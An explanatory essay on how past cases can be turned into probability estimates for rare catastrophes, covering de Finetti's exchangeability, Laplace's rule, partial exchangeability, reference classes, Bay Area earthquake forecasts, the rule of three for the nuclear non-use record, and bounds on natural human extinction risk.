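# Estimating how often rare catastrophes happen: exchangeability, replication and serious AI incidents

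## What has to be assumed before past cases can show how often something happens?

Planners and insurers often need to know how frequently some rare catastrophe happens, such as a large war or a reactor accident. They usually count the past cases and divide by the number of occasions on which one could have occurred. The result describes the past, and it becomes a forecast only if the past cases and the next one count as repetitions of the same thing. For rare catastrophes, that assumption is often the weakest step in the calculation. Probabilists call it exchangeability, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti presented a theorem about it in 1928. People who study serious incidents involving AI systems rely on some version of it whenever they turn a list of incidents into a forecast.

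### A rocket that failed three times

Suppose a rocket has failed 3 times in 200 launches. The raw frequency is 3/200, or 1.5%. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a slightly different estimate, the rule of succession. If an event has occurred $k$ times in $n$ trials, the rule estimates the probability that it will occur on the next trial as $(k+1)/(n+2)$. For the rocket, that is 4/202, or 2.0%. The rule in effect adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, so the estimate is never zero, which is why people use it when a record contains no events.

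Now suppose that all three failures happened in the first 100 launches, and that the engineers then changed the design. The count is still 3 in 200, so both formulas give the same results as before. But the launches since the change, taken alone, give 1/102, about 1.0%, and the launches before it give 4/102, about 3.9%. Someone about to put a satellite on launch 201 would want a figure much nearer to 1.0%. The formulas use only $k$ and $n$, so anyone who applies them to all 200 launches is assuming that it doesn't matter when in the sequence the failures happened.

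The *count* is the number of times the event occurred, here 3. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity the event had, and a *rate* is the count divided by the exposure. Launches are the obvious unit of exposure for a rocket, but an engineer who worries about engine wear might prefer hours of burning. If every launch so far burned the engines for nine minutes, the record covers 30 engine-hours and the rate is 0.1 failures per hour. For another nine-minute flight, both rates give a risk of 1.5%. For an eighteen-minute flight, the rate per launch still gives 1.5%, but the hourly rate gives about 3%.

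The *reference class* is the set of past cases used for the count, such as all 200 launches, the last 100, or every launch of any rocket with that engine. Defining probability as a frequency does not remove the need to choose one. Corrado Gini, who ran the statistical institute where de Finetti worked as a young man, defined it that way. According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), he took probability to be the frequency within a finite collective, and the collective to be the class of cases by which "we deem it fit to regulate our conduct", so his definition still depends on someone's choice of class.

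Finally, *replication* means having many cases produced under conditions similar enough to count as repetitions. A hundred launches of one rocket design from one pad provide a good deal of replication. Cifarelli and Regazzini explain that de Finetti introduced exchangeability to express this situation in terms of probabilities.

### Independent draws and exchangeable ones

Statistics courses usually start from a stronger assumption, that the cases are independent and identically distributed. Cases are identically distributed when the event has the same probability in each one, and independent when the outcomes of some don't change its probability in the others. Throws of a fair die are the standard example.

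If each launch has a known 2% chance of failure, independently of the rest, then past launches teach a forecaster nothing about the next one, and even fifty failures in a row should not change her forecast. De Finetti proved in his 1928 paper (translated into English by Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015) in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*) that, among the phenomena he was considering, seeing an outcome leaves the forecast unchanged only when the chance is known and constant. A forecaster who works from past cases does not know the chance. For her the launches are dependent, because each failure she sees raises her probability that the next will fail.

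Exchangeability allows this dependence but restricts its form. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a set of random variables as exchangeable when every reordering has the same joint distribution. A person who judges 200 launches exchangeable therefore gives the same probability to each of the 1,313,400 ways to place 3 failures among them. Independent, identically distributed variables are always exchangeable. Exchangeable variables also each have the same distribution, but they need not be independent.

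An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how draws can be exchangeable without being independent. The urn starts with one black and one white marble, and each marble drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. Each draw changes the probabilities for the next, so the draws are dependent. Yet black, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and white, black, black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The probability of any sequence depends only on how many marbles of each colour are drawn, not on their order. After $n$ draws, $k$ of them black, the urn holds $n+2$ marbles of which $k+1$ are black, so the probability that the next is black is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule.

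According to de Finetti, the condition holds for throws of a coin and spins of a roulette wheel. It fails for a series of shots by one marksman, who improves with practice and later tires. It also fails for wet days, which come in spells, and for the days on which a neighbour shaves, which are fairly regularly spaced. For doubtful cases, de Finetti suggested asking whether a pattern in the order could be due to chance, or whether some circumstance would probably produce it again in another equivalent run of trials. The redesigned rocket fails this test, because if the engineers ran the whole programme again from the first prototype, one would expect the failures to bunch at the start again.

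The rocket's record alone would not have revealed the redesign. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the standard tool for checking exchangeability, the permutation test. The analyst chooses a statistic before looking at the data, such as the number of failures in the first half, and calculates what share of all reorderings would score at least as high as the actual record. For the rocket, whose three failures all came in the first half, that share is (100 × 99 × 98)/(200 × 199 × 198), or 12%. A pattern that would arise by chance about one time in eight is weak evidence against exchangeability, and three events are too few for the test to reveal much. When catastrophes are rare, passing such a test is therefore also weak evidence for exchangeability, and most of the case for or against it has to come from knowledge of how the events came about.

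### What de Finetti's theorem adds

Write $x_i = 1$ if launch $i$ fails and $x_i = 0$ if it does not, and let $k$ be the number of failures among the first $n$ launches. De Finetti's representation theorem, in the form that Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give it, holds that an infinite sequence of yes-or-no events is exchangeable exactly when there is a distribution $\mu$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every $n$,

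$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\int_0^1 p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}\,d\mu(p).$$

The sequence is a mixture of independent draws, as if someone had secretly picked a chance of failure $p$ from the distribution $\mu$ and each launch then failed or succeeded independently with that chance. If a forecaster judges order to be irrelevant, her probabilities behave as though such a $p$ existed, even if she doesn't believe it does. Only one distribution $\mu$ fits her probabilities, and it represents what she thought about the rocket before the first launch.

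Laplace's rule is the special case in which $\mu$ is uniform, meaning that all values of $p$ are equally likely at the start. Weighting each value by the probability it gives to 3 failures and 197 successes, then averaging, gives 4/202. De Finetti derived the rule this way and complained that people abused it, since it is exact only for the uniform $\mu$. A uniform $\mu$ is an odd choice here because it implies that, before the first launch, every number of failures from 0 to 200 was equally likely. Customers would not have bought launches if they had thought 150 failures were as likely as 3.

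Other starting points are easy to work with. Gini used the family of beta distributions in 1911, in a study of the sex ratio at birth. In that family the estimate becomes $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ act as counts of imaginary failures and successes. Someone who initially expected a failure rate of around 2% might take $a=1$ and $b=49$. All 200 launches then give 4/250, or 1.6%, compared with 2.0% under Laplace's rule. The 100 launches since the redesign give 1/150, or 0.7%, compared with 1.0%. Changing the starting point lowers the first estimate by about a fifth and the second by about a third, and the effect would be larger with a shorter record.

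De Finetti showed that as the record grows, the forecast for later frequencies approaches the observed frequency, for any initial $\mu$ that did not rule out frequencies near the observed one. This result justifies estimating a probability from a count. The number of cases needed depends on how rare the event is. After 3 failures in 200 launches, with the uniform $\mu$, the estimate of 2.0% still has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, or half the estimate, mostly because the record contains only three failures.

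### When there can only be so many cases

The theorem is about infinite sequences, but applying it doesn't require infinitely many rocket launches. De Finetti asked only that one could carry out, or at least conceive of, any number of further trials. One must still judge the launches exchangeable however many more are added. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* states that the only exchangeable laws for infinite sequences are mixtures of independent draws, while finite sequences can have other exchangeable laws.

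The smallest counterexample has two draws. Two rockets are in a hangar, and exactly one has a valve that will destroy it, but we can't tell which. Failure then success and success then failure each have probability 1/2, so the pair is exchangeable. Two failures are impossible, so the average of $p^2$ in the integral above must be zero, which requires $\mu$ to put all its weight on $p=0$. Two successes are also impossible, so the average of $(1-p)^2$ must be zero, which requires all the weight to be on $p=1$. No distribution can do both, so the integral can't represent this pair. The pair also can't be the start of an exchangeable set of three, because every two of the three would have to contain exactly one failure, and at least two of any three outcomes are the same.

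In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980), Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error from treating $k$ observed cases as a mixture of independent draws when they are part of an exchangeable sequence of only $n$ cases. Given the total number of failures among the $n$, exchangeability makes observing the $k$ cases equivalent to drawing $k$ balls from an urn without putting any back. A mixture of independent draws corresponds to putting each ball back. The two procedures hardly differ when the urn is large compared with the sample. If each case has $c$ possible outcomes, the variation distance between the two is at most $2ck/n$. This distance is twice the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under the two procedures, so for yes-or-no outcomes that difference is at most $2k/n$.

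For 200 observed launches out of a possible 20,000, the error from treating them as independent draws with an unknown chance is therefore at most 2%. For 200 out of a possible 400, the bound is 100%, which is no constraint. The bound is weaker if the cases differ in more than whether the event occurred, for instance in the number of deaths. With no limit on the possible outcomes, the bound on the variation distance becomes $k(k-1)/n$, and it takes about a million possible cases to bring the error for 200 observations down to 2%. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that these rates can't be improved in general.

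A forecaster with a small, closed set of cases can still learn from frequencies, but she has to treat the past cases as a sample from a definite population and guess the make-up of the rest. *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem'* (2015) takes this approach and makes more precise the informal rule that proportions in a sample predict proportions in the population. In taking this approach, she gives up talking about an underlying chance that the cases share.

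### Cases that are alike only within groups

The rocket with a redesign in the middle needs something between one exchangeable sequence and no exchangeability whatever. De Finetti supplied it in a talk at Geneva in 1937. Events that fall into several groups are *partially exchangeable* when one can reorder the cases within each group, but not move them from group to group, without changing any probability. Shuffling the first 100 launches among themselves makes no difference, and neither does shuffling the last 100. Swapping launch 20 with launch 150 does. (Later writers also apply the name to sequences in which the number of transitions between states matters and their order does not, which suits the wet and dry days better.)

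A version of the representation theorem holds here too. With an old design that failed $k_1$ times in $n_1$ launches and a new one that failed $k_2$ times in $n_2$, and assuming that both groups could go on indefinitely, the probability of the record is

$$\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 p_1^{k_1}(1-p_1)^{n_1-k_1}\;p_2^{k_2}(1-p_2)^{n_2-k_2}\,d\mu(p_1,p_2).$$

There are now two unknown chances, and $\mu$ describes how the forecaster thinks they are related. If she is sure that the redesign changed nothing, she puts all the weight of $\mu$ on $p_1=p_2$, and with a uniform starting point her estimate is again 2.0%. If she thinks that the old design has no bearing on the new one, her estimate is 1.0%. If she starts by giving these two views even odds, her estimate is 1.8%, because the record of three early failures and no later ones is about six times as probable under a single shared chance as under two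 unrelated ones.

That last figure is suspect, again because of the uniform distribution. It makes a redesigned rocket that fails half the time as likely as one that almost never fails, so the hypothesis of a separate chance gives a low probability to a clean run of 100 launches. An engineer who knew which part had failed, and had seen the replacement, would start from a different $\mu$ and end up much closer to 1%. A middle option between pooling the groups and separating them is to weight each old case by its similarity to the new one.

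### Whose judgement it is

Exchangeability is a judgement based on what someone knows, so a person can treat launches as exchangeable even if their physical chances of failure differed. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% for the old design and 1% for the new one. A clerk has the 200 outcomes on unlabelled cards in a shuffled stack. She has no reason to expect failure on one card more than on another, so she gives each card a 2% probability of failure, and the sequence is exchangeable for her. An engineer who has the launch dates can tell the designs apart and so can't treat the sequence as exchangeable, but neither of them has made a mistake. If the clerk learned the dates, she could no longer treat the cards as exchangeable either, even though the rockets' physical chances of failure would be the same as before.

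De Finetti concluded from this that the choice of a probability law for a series of events is subjective, and that any forecast based on past frequencies is therefore subjective too, even one that looks like plain arithmetic. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with linking frequency to probability as degree of belief, which made the subjective view usable in practice. De Finetti's own test somewhat limits people's freedom to count whatever cases suit them. Before pooling two sets of cases, they should look for a circumstance that sets them apart, and if they refuse to pool them, they should be able to name one.

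The judgement of exchangeability must also cover the case being forecast. In their book on prediction methods with guaranteed error rates, Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that all $n+1$ observations, the $n$ past ones and the next, are exchangeable. If launch 201 will carry the heaviest payload yet, it differs from the 200 earlier launches in a way that affects the chance of failure. Their failure rate is then for a different kind of flight, however similar they are to one another.

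## Can an event that happens once, to the whole world, count as one draw among many?

Launch 201 had 200 earlier launches behind it, even if they differed from it, but some catastrophes have no such record. A year in which the grain harvest failed on every continent would be a *one-off global event*, meaning that it would affect the whole world at once and have no parallel instances elsewhere. A forecaster studying a harvest failure in one region can compare it with regions where the harvest didn't fail, but she has no other world to compare with a global failure.

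Exchangeability requires that the order of cases not affect their probability, so a single case, which has only one order, always satisfies it. A forecaster can therefore put the chance of a global harvest failure at one in a million or at 90% and still meet the condition. Laplace's rule, applied to zero trials, gives (0+1)/(0+2), or one half, but that figure comes entirely from the uniform prior it assumes.

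Exchangeability constrains a forecaster only when she judges at least two cases exchangeable, such as last year and next year. Her estimate therefore depends on which cases she treats as comparable. She can divide history into periods, pool different hazards or places, or draw simulated worlds from a model. She can also do without repeated cases and report how strongly she believes the event will happen.

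### Cutting history into periods

Here the repeated unit is a stretch of time, usually a year. Suppose a region has 200 years of harvest records and the harvest failed in ten of those years. The table compares two ways those ten failures could have been distributed over the 200 years.

| | Failures arrive independently | Failures all fall in two bad decades |
|---|---|---|
| Years with a failure | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
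| Chance of a failure within a decade, worked out from the yearly share | 40% | 40% |
| Decades with a failure | about 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The second row comes from the chance of ten good years in a row, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ is 40%. Ten independent failures will fall in about eight of the twenty decades, so counting decades gives the same answer as counting years. If the failures are clustered, counting decades gives a quarter of that answer. The rate is ten failures in 200 years whichever unit one uses. But someone deciding how much grain to store for the next decade needs the chance of at least one failure, which depends on the unit.

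Clustering also makes the forecast for next year unreliable. If the five failures in each bad decade came in consecutive years, then another failure came the next year in eight of the ten cases. The chance of a failure is therefore about 80% after a year with a failure and about 1% after a year without one, so the overall figure of 5% is badly wrong in both situations.

Events can also be more regular than chance would make them. The US Geological Survey's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* gives the example of a fault that builds up 100 inches of strain in a century and releases all of it in one earthquake. If the earthquake is equally likely at any time, its chance is 1% in any given year. If it comes exactly once every 100 years, the chance is 0% for 99 years and 100% in the hundredth. In both cases, the long-run rate is one earthquake per century.

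The count works as a forecast only if the periods, including the next one, are exchangeable. There must be no trend, and a bad period must not make the following one more likely to be bad. Longer periods help with the second requirement, because a whole cluster can fit inside one. But 200 years contain only two centuries, and if a region ploughed with horses in the first and tractors in the second, the two are hardly exchangeable.

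### Pooling hazards, technologies or places

The repeated unit can also be a place, a hazard or a technology observed over time. Suppose the world has six grain regions and their pooled records show a failure in 5% of region-years. To estimate the chance that all six fail in the same year, a forecaster also has to assume how their failures are related. If the regions fail independently, the chance is 0.05⁶, or about one in 64 million per year. If a huge volcanic eruption would spoil all six harvests together, and one comes every thousand years, the chance is at least one in a thousand per year. The pooled records may give a good estimate of the regional rate, but they contain almost no information about which assumption is right unless they cover such an eruption.

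She might instead pool different dangers. If one of the last twenty powerful new technologies had caused a global disaster, she could give the next one a 5% chance of causing one. This requires that she know of no important difference between the next technology and those twenty. She must also have chosen the twenty without regard to how they turned out, which is difficult because harmful technologies are easier to remember.

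In *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain* (2022), the Berkeley statistician Philip Stark gives a small example of what pooling can hide. A consultant modelled bird deaths at the Altamont Pass wind farm in California by treating each bird's approach to a turbine as the toss of a biased coin, which determined whether the bird hit it. The bias depended on the turbine's site and design, but not on the bird's species or the weather. The model also treated the tosses as independent, although some raptors fly in groups. To estimate the chance of a war in the Middle East, for example, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Offer Lieberman and David Schmeidler would instead weight each past case by its similarity to the present one.

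### Drawing worlds from a model

In a simulation, the repeated unit is one run of the model. Suppose researchers run a model of climate and crops 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the quantities they don't know. The harvest fails everywhere in 300 runs, so they report a probability of 3%. The runs are exchangeable because the researchers programmed them to be, and the sampling error is less than 0.2 percentage points. A million runs would reduce it to a tenth of that.

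But suppose that nearly all the simulated failures follow volcanic eruptions, and that the researchers could just as reasonably have assumed twice as many eruptions. They would then have reported nearly 6%, and more runs would not show which assumption was right. Simulation of this kind works out the consequences of an assumed distribution and is, as Stark puts it, a substitute for doing an integral.

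Real forecasts use this method. Butler (2005), in *25% probability of 7.0 earthquake hitting San Francisco by 2025*, reports that Virtual California, a simulation built by researchers at the University of California, Davis, gave at least a 25% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area within twenty years. Whether or not one happened in that time, the outcome could not refute a figure of 25%.

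For such a number to apply to the real world, the model has to be right about whatever produces the catastrophe. This requirement is strict because small errors can grow in a non-linear model. Bradley, Frigg and colleagues argue that if such a model's structure is even slightly imperfect, treating its output as probabilities for decisions can be seriously misleading. Checking the model against events is also hard. Allen et al. note in *Model error in weather and climate forecasting* that a forecast that gets the warming to 2020 wrong will probably get 2050 wrong too, so the two dates in effect provide only one test. They see the same difficulty with a 100-year storm, and add that the errors that matter may differ between events of different sizes. A crop model that does well in ordinary years may therefore still fail in a catastrophic one.

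### Giving up repetition

The forecaster can also drop the search for comparable cases and offer her 3% as a degree of belief. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways of giving such a number a meaning. In the first, 3% means she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 3 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. This bet is awkward for a global catastrophe because the winner may be unable to collect. In the second, 3% means she is as uncertain about the harvest as she would be about drawing a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls in 100, so only the draw from the urn has to be repeatable.

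Her beliefs must obey the rules of probability, but even absurd opinions can do that. For anyone else to rely on her 3%, she must also know something about harvests and be good at expressing that knowledge as a probability. Stark doubts that people have this skill. He compares combining beliefs with data to guessing an object's weight by thinking hard about it, then treating the guess as a second reading from the scales. People misjudge weights even with the object in their hands. His comparison is a good reason not to treat a belief as a measurement, but it doesn't show that a person without scales should have no opinion about the weight.

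### The reference class problem

Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases has to choose which cases to count, though this is often seen as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Suppose a region's next growing season will follow a large eruption, and farmers will sow a hardy variety. The harvest failed in 4 of the 20 past years that followed an eruption (20%) and in 1 of the 100 past years when farmers sowed the hardy variety (1%). No past year had both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but here the narrowest class is empty, and the failure rates in the two next broader classes differ by a factor of twenty.

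Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that switching to another interpretation of probability doesn't avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. The classical interpretation divides the number of favourable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so the answer depends on how one splits up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how far evidence supports a claim, and someone still has to choose the evidence and the language for describing it. A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. If it shows itself in repeated trials, one must decide whether the set-up for next season includes the eruption, the seed or the price of fertiliser.

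Subjectivists can consult their own beliefs, but Hájek argues that this avoids the problem only if their sole rule is that beliefs be consistent with one another. That rule gives no reason to use the resulting probabilities as a guide to action, and he calls such an account a "no-theory" theory. If subjectivists add a rule that connects beliefs to the world, such as that a belief should match the observed frequency, they have to say which frequency. He also criticizes propensity theories that assign a tendency to a single event without explaining why anyone should be guided by it.

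Hájek then divides the problem in two. The first part is the metaphysical question of what *the* probability of the harvest failing is. He thinks this question is a mistake, because probability is basically a relation between an event and a condition. The harvest has one probability of failing given an eruption and another given the hardy seed, and the two don't conflict. The second part, which is the one that matters to a forecaster, is which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on. Hájek concedes that this remains unsolved.

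*The propensity theory* (2007) proposes to solve the problem for single cases by restating propensities in terms of causes, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. This would help with the harvest if agronomists knew how ash and seed varieties affect yields, because they could combine the two effects without having seen a year with both. It helps less when people disagree about the mechanism of a catastrophe. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) agrees with Hájek that changing the interpretation of probability doesn't solve the problem, and takes the real question to be which objective considerations should constrain people's beliefs.

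*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that people who make many predictions at once, as insurers do, can use purely statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently, though these tools can't solve it for an individual case. They therefore don't solve it for someone forecasting a one-off global event.

### What a 70% chance of an earthquake means

In 1999 a working group of more than 100 scientists, convened by the US Geological Survey, estimated a 70% chance, plus or minus 10%, of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. The group did much more than count past earthquakes. According to USGS, it started from a balance between the strain that moving plates add to the faults and the slip that releases it. The plates move past each other at 1.5 inches a year across the region, and the group used satellite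 measurements and geology to divide that motion among the faults.

To estimate how often the faults had broken, they used seismograph records from about 1900 onward, accounts of damage from earlier decades, and trenches for older earthquakes. A trench at El Cerrito showed evidence of four to seven large earthquakes on the Hayward Fault in 2,200 years. They divided the faults into segments that could break alone or together, and used models that combined steady plate motion with a random process. They also allowed for interactions between faults, because large earthquakes had been frequent in the late 1800s and became rare after the great earthquake of 1906 relieved the strain. For small or unknown faults, they used the historical rate. When they were unsure which option to choose, they took a weighted average of the alternatives.

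In 2003, Stark and David Freedman, Diaconis's co-author on finite sequences, examined this figure. According to a reading-group post, *What is the chance of an earthquake* (2018), their central question was what the number means. Stark has since reviewed the possible answers again for a magnitude 8 earthquake in the Bay Area within fifty years. The region has no symmetry like that of a die, so nobody can count equally likely outcomes. A frequency would require repeating the next fifty years many times, which is impossible even in principle. The number does have a meaning as a degree of belief, but it then describes the scientists' beliefs rather than the faults.

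Stark says a probability model can also be read as a commitment to predictions that later data can check, but that the earthquake models have done badly on such checks. It can also be read as a metaphor, as if each year's outcome were a card drawn from an earthquake deck. He thinks most such numbers arise this way, and that nothing in the physics supports it. To infer a 1% yearly chance from one magnitude 8 earthquake per century, an analyst must assume that a random process produced the rate and that the process doesn't change. The analyst must also ignore the fact that earthquakes cluster, so strongly that simply predicting another one nearby soon after each large one works quite well.

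The margin of plus or minus 10% makes the figure even harder to interpret. If 70% already expresses all of the group's uncertainty, it isn't clear what a margin around it could describe. If 70% estimates a frequency in nature, the margin makes sense, but the weights used to calculate the 70% were judgements about models. Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, conclude that neither a purely subjective nor a purely frequentist reading is adequate for seismic hazard, and want to combine the two.

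*Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models* (2018) asks the analyst to name a collection of past and future observations that she judges exchangeable after accounting for certain explanatory variables. That collection has a definite frequency, and data can contradict a model's prediction of it. Suppose a hazard map gives each of 1,000 sites a 2% chance of severe shaking in fifty years. We would then expect about 20 sites to experience it. If 60 did, and they were too far apart to be shaken by the same earthquake, that would be strong evidence against the map. Stark mentions three recent destructive earthquakes in places that hazard maps had shown as relatively safe, but it is hard to judge the maps by these misses without knowing how many places they showed as relatively safe.

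This gives the mapping method a track record, which answers part of Freedman and Stark's complaint, but the Bay Area before 2030 is still not a repeated trial. A harvest failure on every continent has no equivalent of the other 999 sites.

### Numbers that come with their basis

Stark asks us to imagine a group of 100 people, one of whom will be killed next year. If the killers will draw lots, he accepts that each person's chance is 1%. If they will shoot the tallest, he says there is no probability, since each person either is the tallest or isn't. A group member who knows nothing about anyone's height, including her own, could still put her chance at 1%. But she would change that figure once she looked around the room, whereas looking around would not change it if the killers were drawing lots. The figure alone therefore doesn't show whether it comes from a random draw or from ignorance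 of people's heights.

Terje Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, accepts such numbers as long as analysts also state what they are based on. Flage and colleagues, including Aven, write the probability of an event $A$ as $P(A\mid K)$, where $K$ is the background knowledge behind it. Two analysts can reach the same number even if one has plenty of relevant data, reliable models and experts who agree, while the other has hardly any data and has filled the gaps with strong assumptions. An analyst can state $P(A\mid K)$ even for an event that belongs to no exchangeable sequence.

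Some statisticians hold that probability is the only measure of uncertainty anyone needs. Flage and colleagues think this can work when the person who assesses the risk also makes the decision. But usually an expert gives the probability to a politician who doesn't share the expert's knowledge and can't tell how much the expert knew, so they want the expert to report that knowledge too. A slide from Aven in *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* applies this to food, which counts as safe only if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough.

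The same slides show a probability below one in ten million that holds only if an assumption is true. If there is a 1% chance that the assumption is false, and the event would then have a 1% chance of happening, the overall probability is about one in ten thousand, a thousand times the reported limit. Most of the risk of a rare catastrophe can therefore come from the chance that the analyst's assumptions are wrong.

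An analyst can try to express some of this by giving a range instead of a single number. If experts agree on the probability of harvest failure for any given eruption rate but disagree about the rate, they may still agree on the lowest and highest results. Flage and colleagues warn that such a range can be very wide, and that agreeing on two numbers may be no easier than agreeing on one. The Bay Area estimates have a wide range. For 2003 to 2032, USGS's *Earthquake Odds* gives an average of 62%, but the figure could be as low as 37% or as high as 87%, depending on the modelling choices.

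Aven's approach doesn't answer Stark's objection to the meaning of the number, since $P(A\mid K)$ is openly a statement about what someone knows. It also gives the politician no way to decide how much to discount a probability with weak knowledge behind it. Stark suggests asking how best to spend $10 million on strengthening a building, rather than how to give it a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. That works for someone with a fixed budget and a building, but whoever sets the budget still has to compare earthquakes with other dangers. Stating the basis for a probability helps with that comparison. If the researchers who reported a 3% chance of global harvest failure also state how many eruptions they assumed, a reader who expects twice as many can change the figure to about 6%.

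## What does a long record without a catastrophe show?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the calendar years 1946 to 2025 give 80 years of exposure and a count of zero. The raw rate is therefore zero, which hardly anyone would accept as a forecast. The record is still evidence against high rates. If countries used nuclear weapons in one year out of five on average, the chance of 80 years without any use would be less than one in 50 million.

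### The rule of three

Suppose that the chance of nuclear use is the same number $p$ in every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of 80 years without it is $(1-p)^{80}$, which is 45% if $p$ is 1% and only 0.02% if $p$ is 10%. Statisticians often draw the line at the value of $p$ that gives the observed record a 5% chance. For $n$ trials without an event, that value solves

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3.$$

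When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the upper bound is about $3/n$, which is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can't rule out that it affects 3% of patients.

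For the nuclear record, $3/80$ is 3.75%, and solving the equation exactly gives 3.7%. If the yearly chance were higher than that, 80 years without a catastrophe would occur less than one time in twenty. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the yearly chance is below 3.7%, because that probability also depends on the prior, the distribution $\mu$ that the forecaster started with.

The bound is also not an estimate of the true frequency, which may be much lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make side effects not seen in testing look more common than they are. It explains that regulatory guidance applies the rule to some side effects that doctors report only after a drug goes on sale. If the company had tested the drug on 300 patients and seen no case, the rule would give a frequency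 of up to 1%, even if the side effect occurred in only one user in 100,000.

### Why the prior matters so much

Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/82, or 1.2%, for the next year. Many statisticians prefer a prior that Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, derived from a rule that gives the same answer whether the analyst describes the unknown quantity as a chance, as odds or in some other equivalent way. For yes-or-no events, the *Jeffreys prior* is the beta distribution with half an imaginary event and half an imaginary non-event. It puts more weight than the uniform prior on chances near 0 and near 1, and gives 0.5/81, or 0.6%, about half of Laplace's figure.

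If nuclear weapons had been used in 20 of the 80 years, the two priors would have given 25.6% and 25.3%. In the formula used earlier for the rocket, $(k+a)/(n+a+b)$, changing $a$ from 1 to 1/2 makes little difference when $k$ is 20. When $k$ is zero, the numerator is just $a$, so halving $a$ halves the estimate. When there are no events, a third standard prior, which adds no imaginary cases, gives an estimate of zero and doesn't produce a proper probability distribution.

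Statisticians have not agreed on a default prior. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable way to handle a zero count without a prior, and compared several. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among those meant to express no prior information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using whatever the analyst knows, partly because supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. A forecaster who had expected nuclear use in about one year in ten might take $a=1$ and $b=9$, and would now estimate the annual probability at 1.1%. One who had expected it in one year in 200, with $a=1$ and $b=199$, would now estimate 0.4%.

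The same work warns against using the upper bound to be on the safe side. At 3.7% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear use in the next 80 years is 95%, because 3.7% is the rate that gives 80 clean years a 5% chance. The uniform prior gives 50%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 29%. A government that planned on 95% would be treating the highest rate it couldn't rule out as the rate it expected.

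The estimate also depends on the starting date, because a record that begins just after the last event will contain no events. Adding 1945 gives one year with nuclear use in 81, which doubles Laplace's estimate to 2.4% and triples the Jeffreys estimate to 1.8%. One reason to leave 1945 out is that a world war was under way and only one country had the bomb. But that is a judgement about exchangeability, and the forecaster should make it without considering how it changes the estimate.

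### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

A much longer record gives a much lower bound. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the survival of humanity to put an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes. Survival is evidence about all natural dangers together, including those that nobody has identified. Adding up the risks from known dangers, such as asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions, might leave some out.

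Their most cautious starting point is a set of fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia, about 195,000 years old, which they round to 200,000. They also tried an older fossil from Morocco, the split between our ancestors and the Neanderthals, and the origin of the genus *Homo*. If the rate of extinction is a constant $\mu$ per year, the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

$$P(T\ge t)=e^{-\mu t},$$

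where $T$ is how long humanity lasts. They then looked for rates so high that survival would have been very unlikely compared with a baseline rate of one in 100 million a year. The table shows the resulting limits for two cut-offs.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk if survival had a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly risk if it had a relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
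|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | about 1 in 255,000 | about 1 in 43,000 |
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The calculation is the rule of three with a different constant. The 3 becomes 2.3 for a cut-off of one in ten and 13.8 for a cut-off of one in a million.

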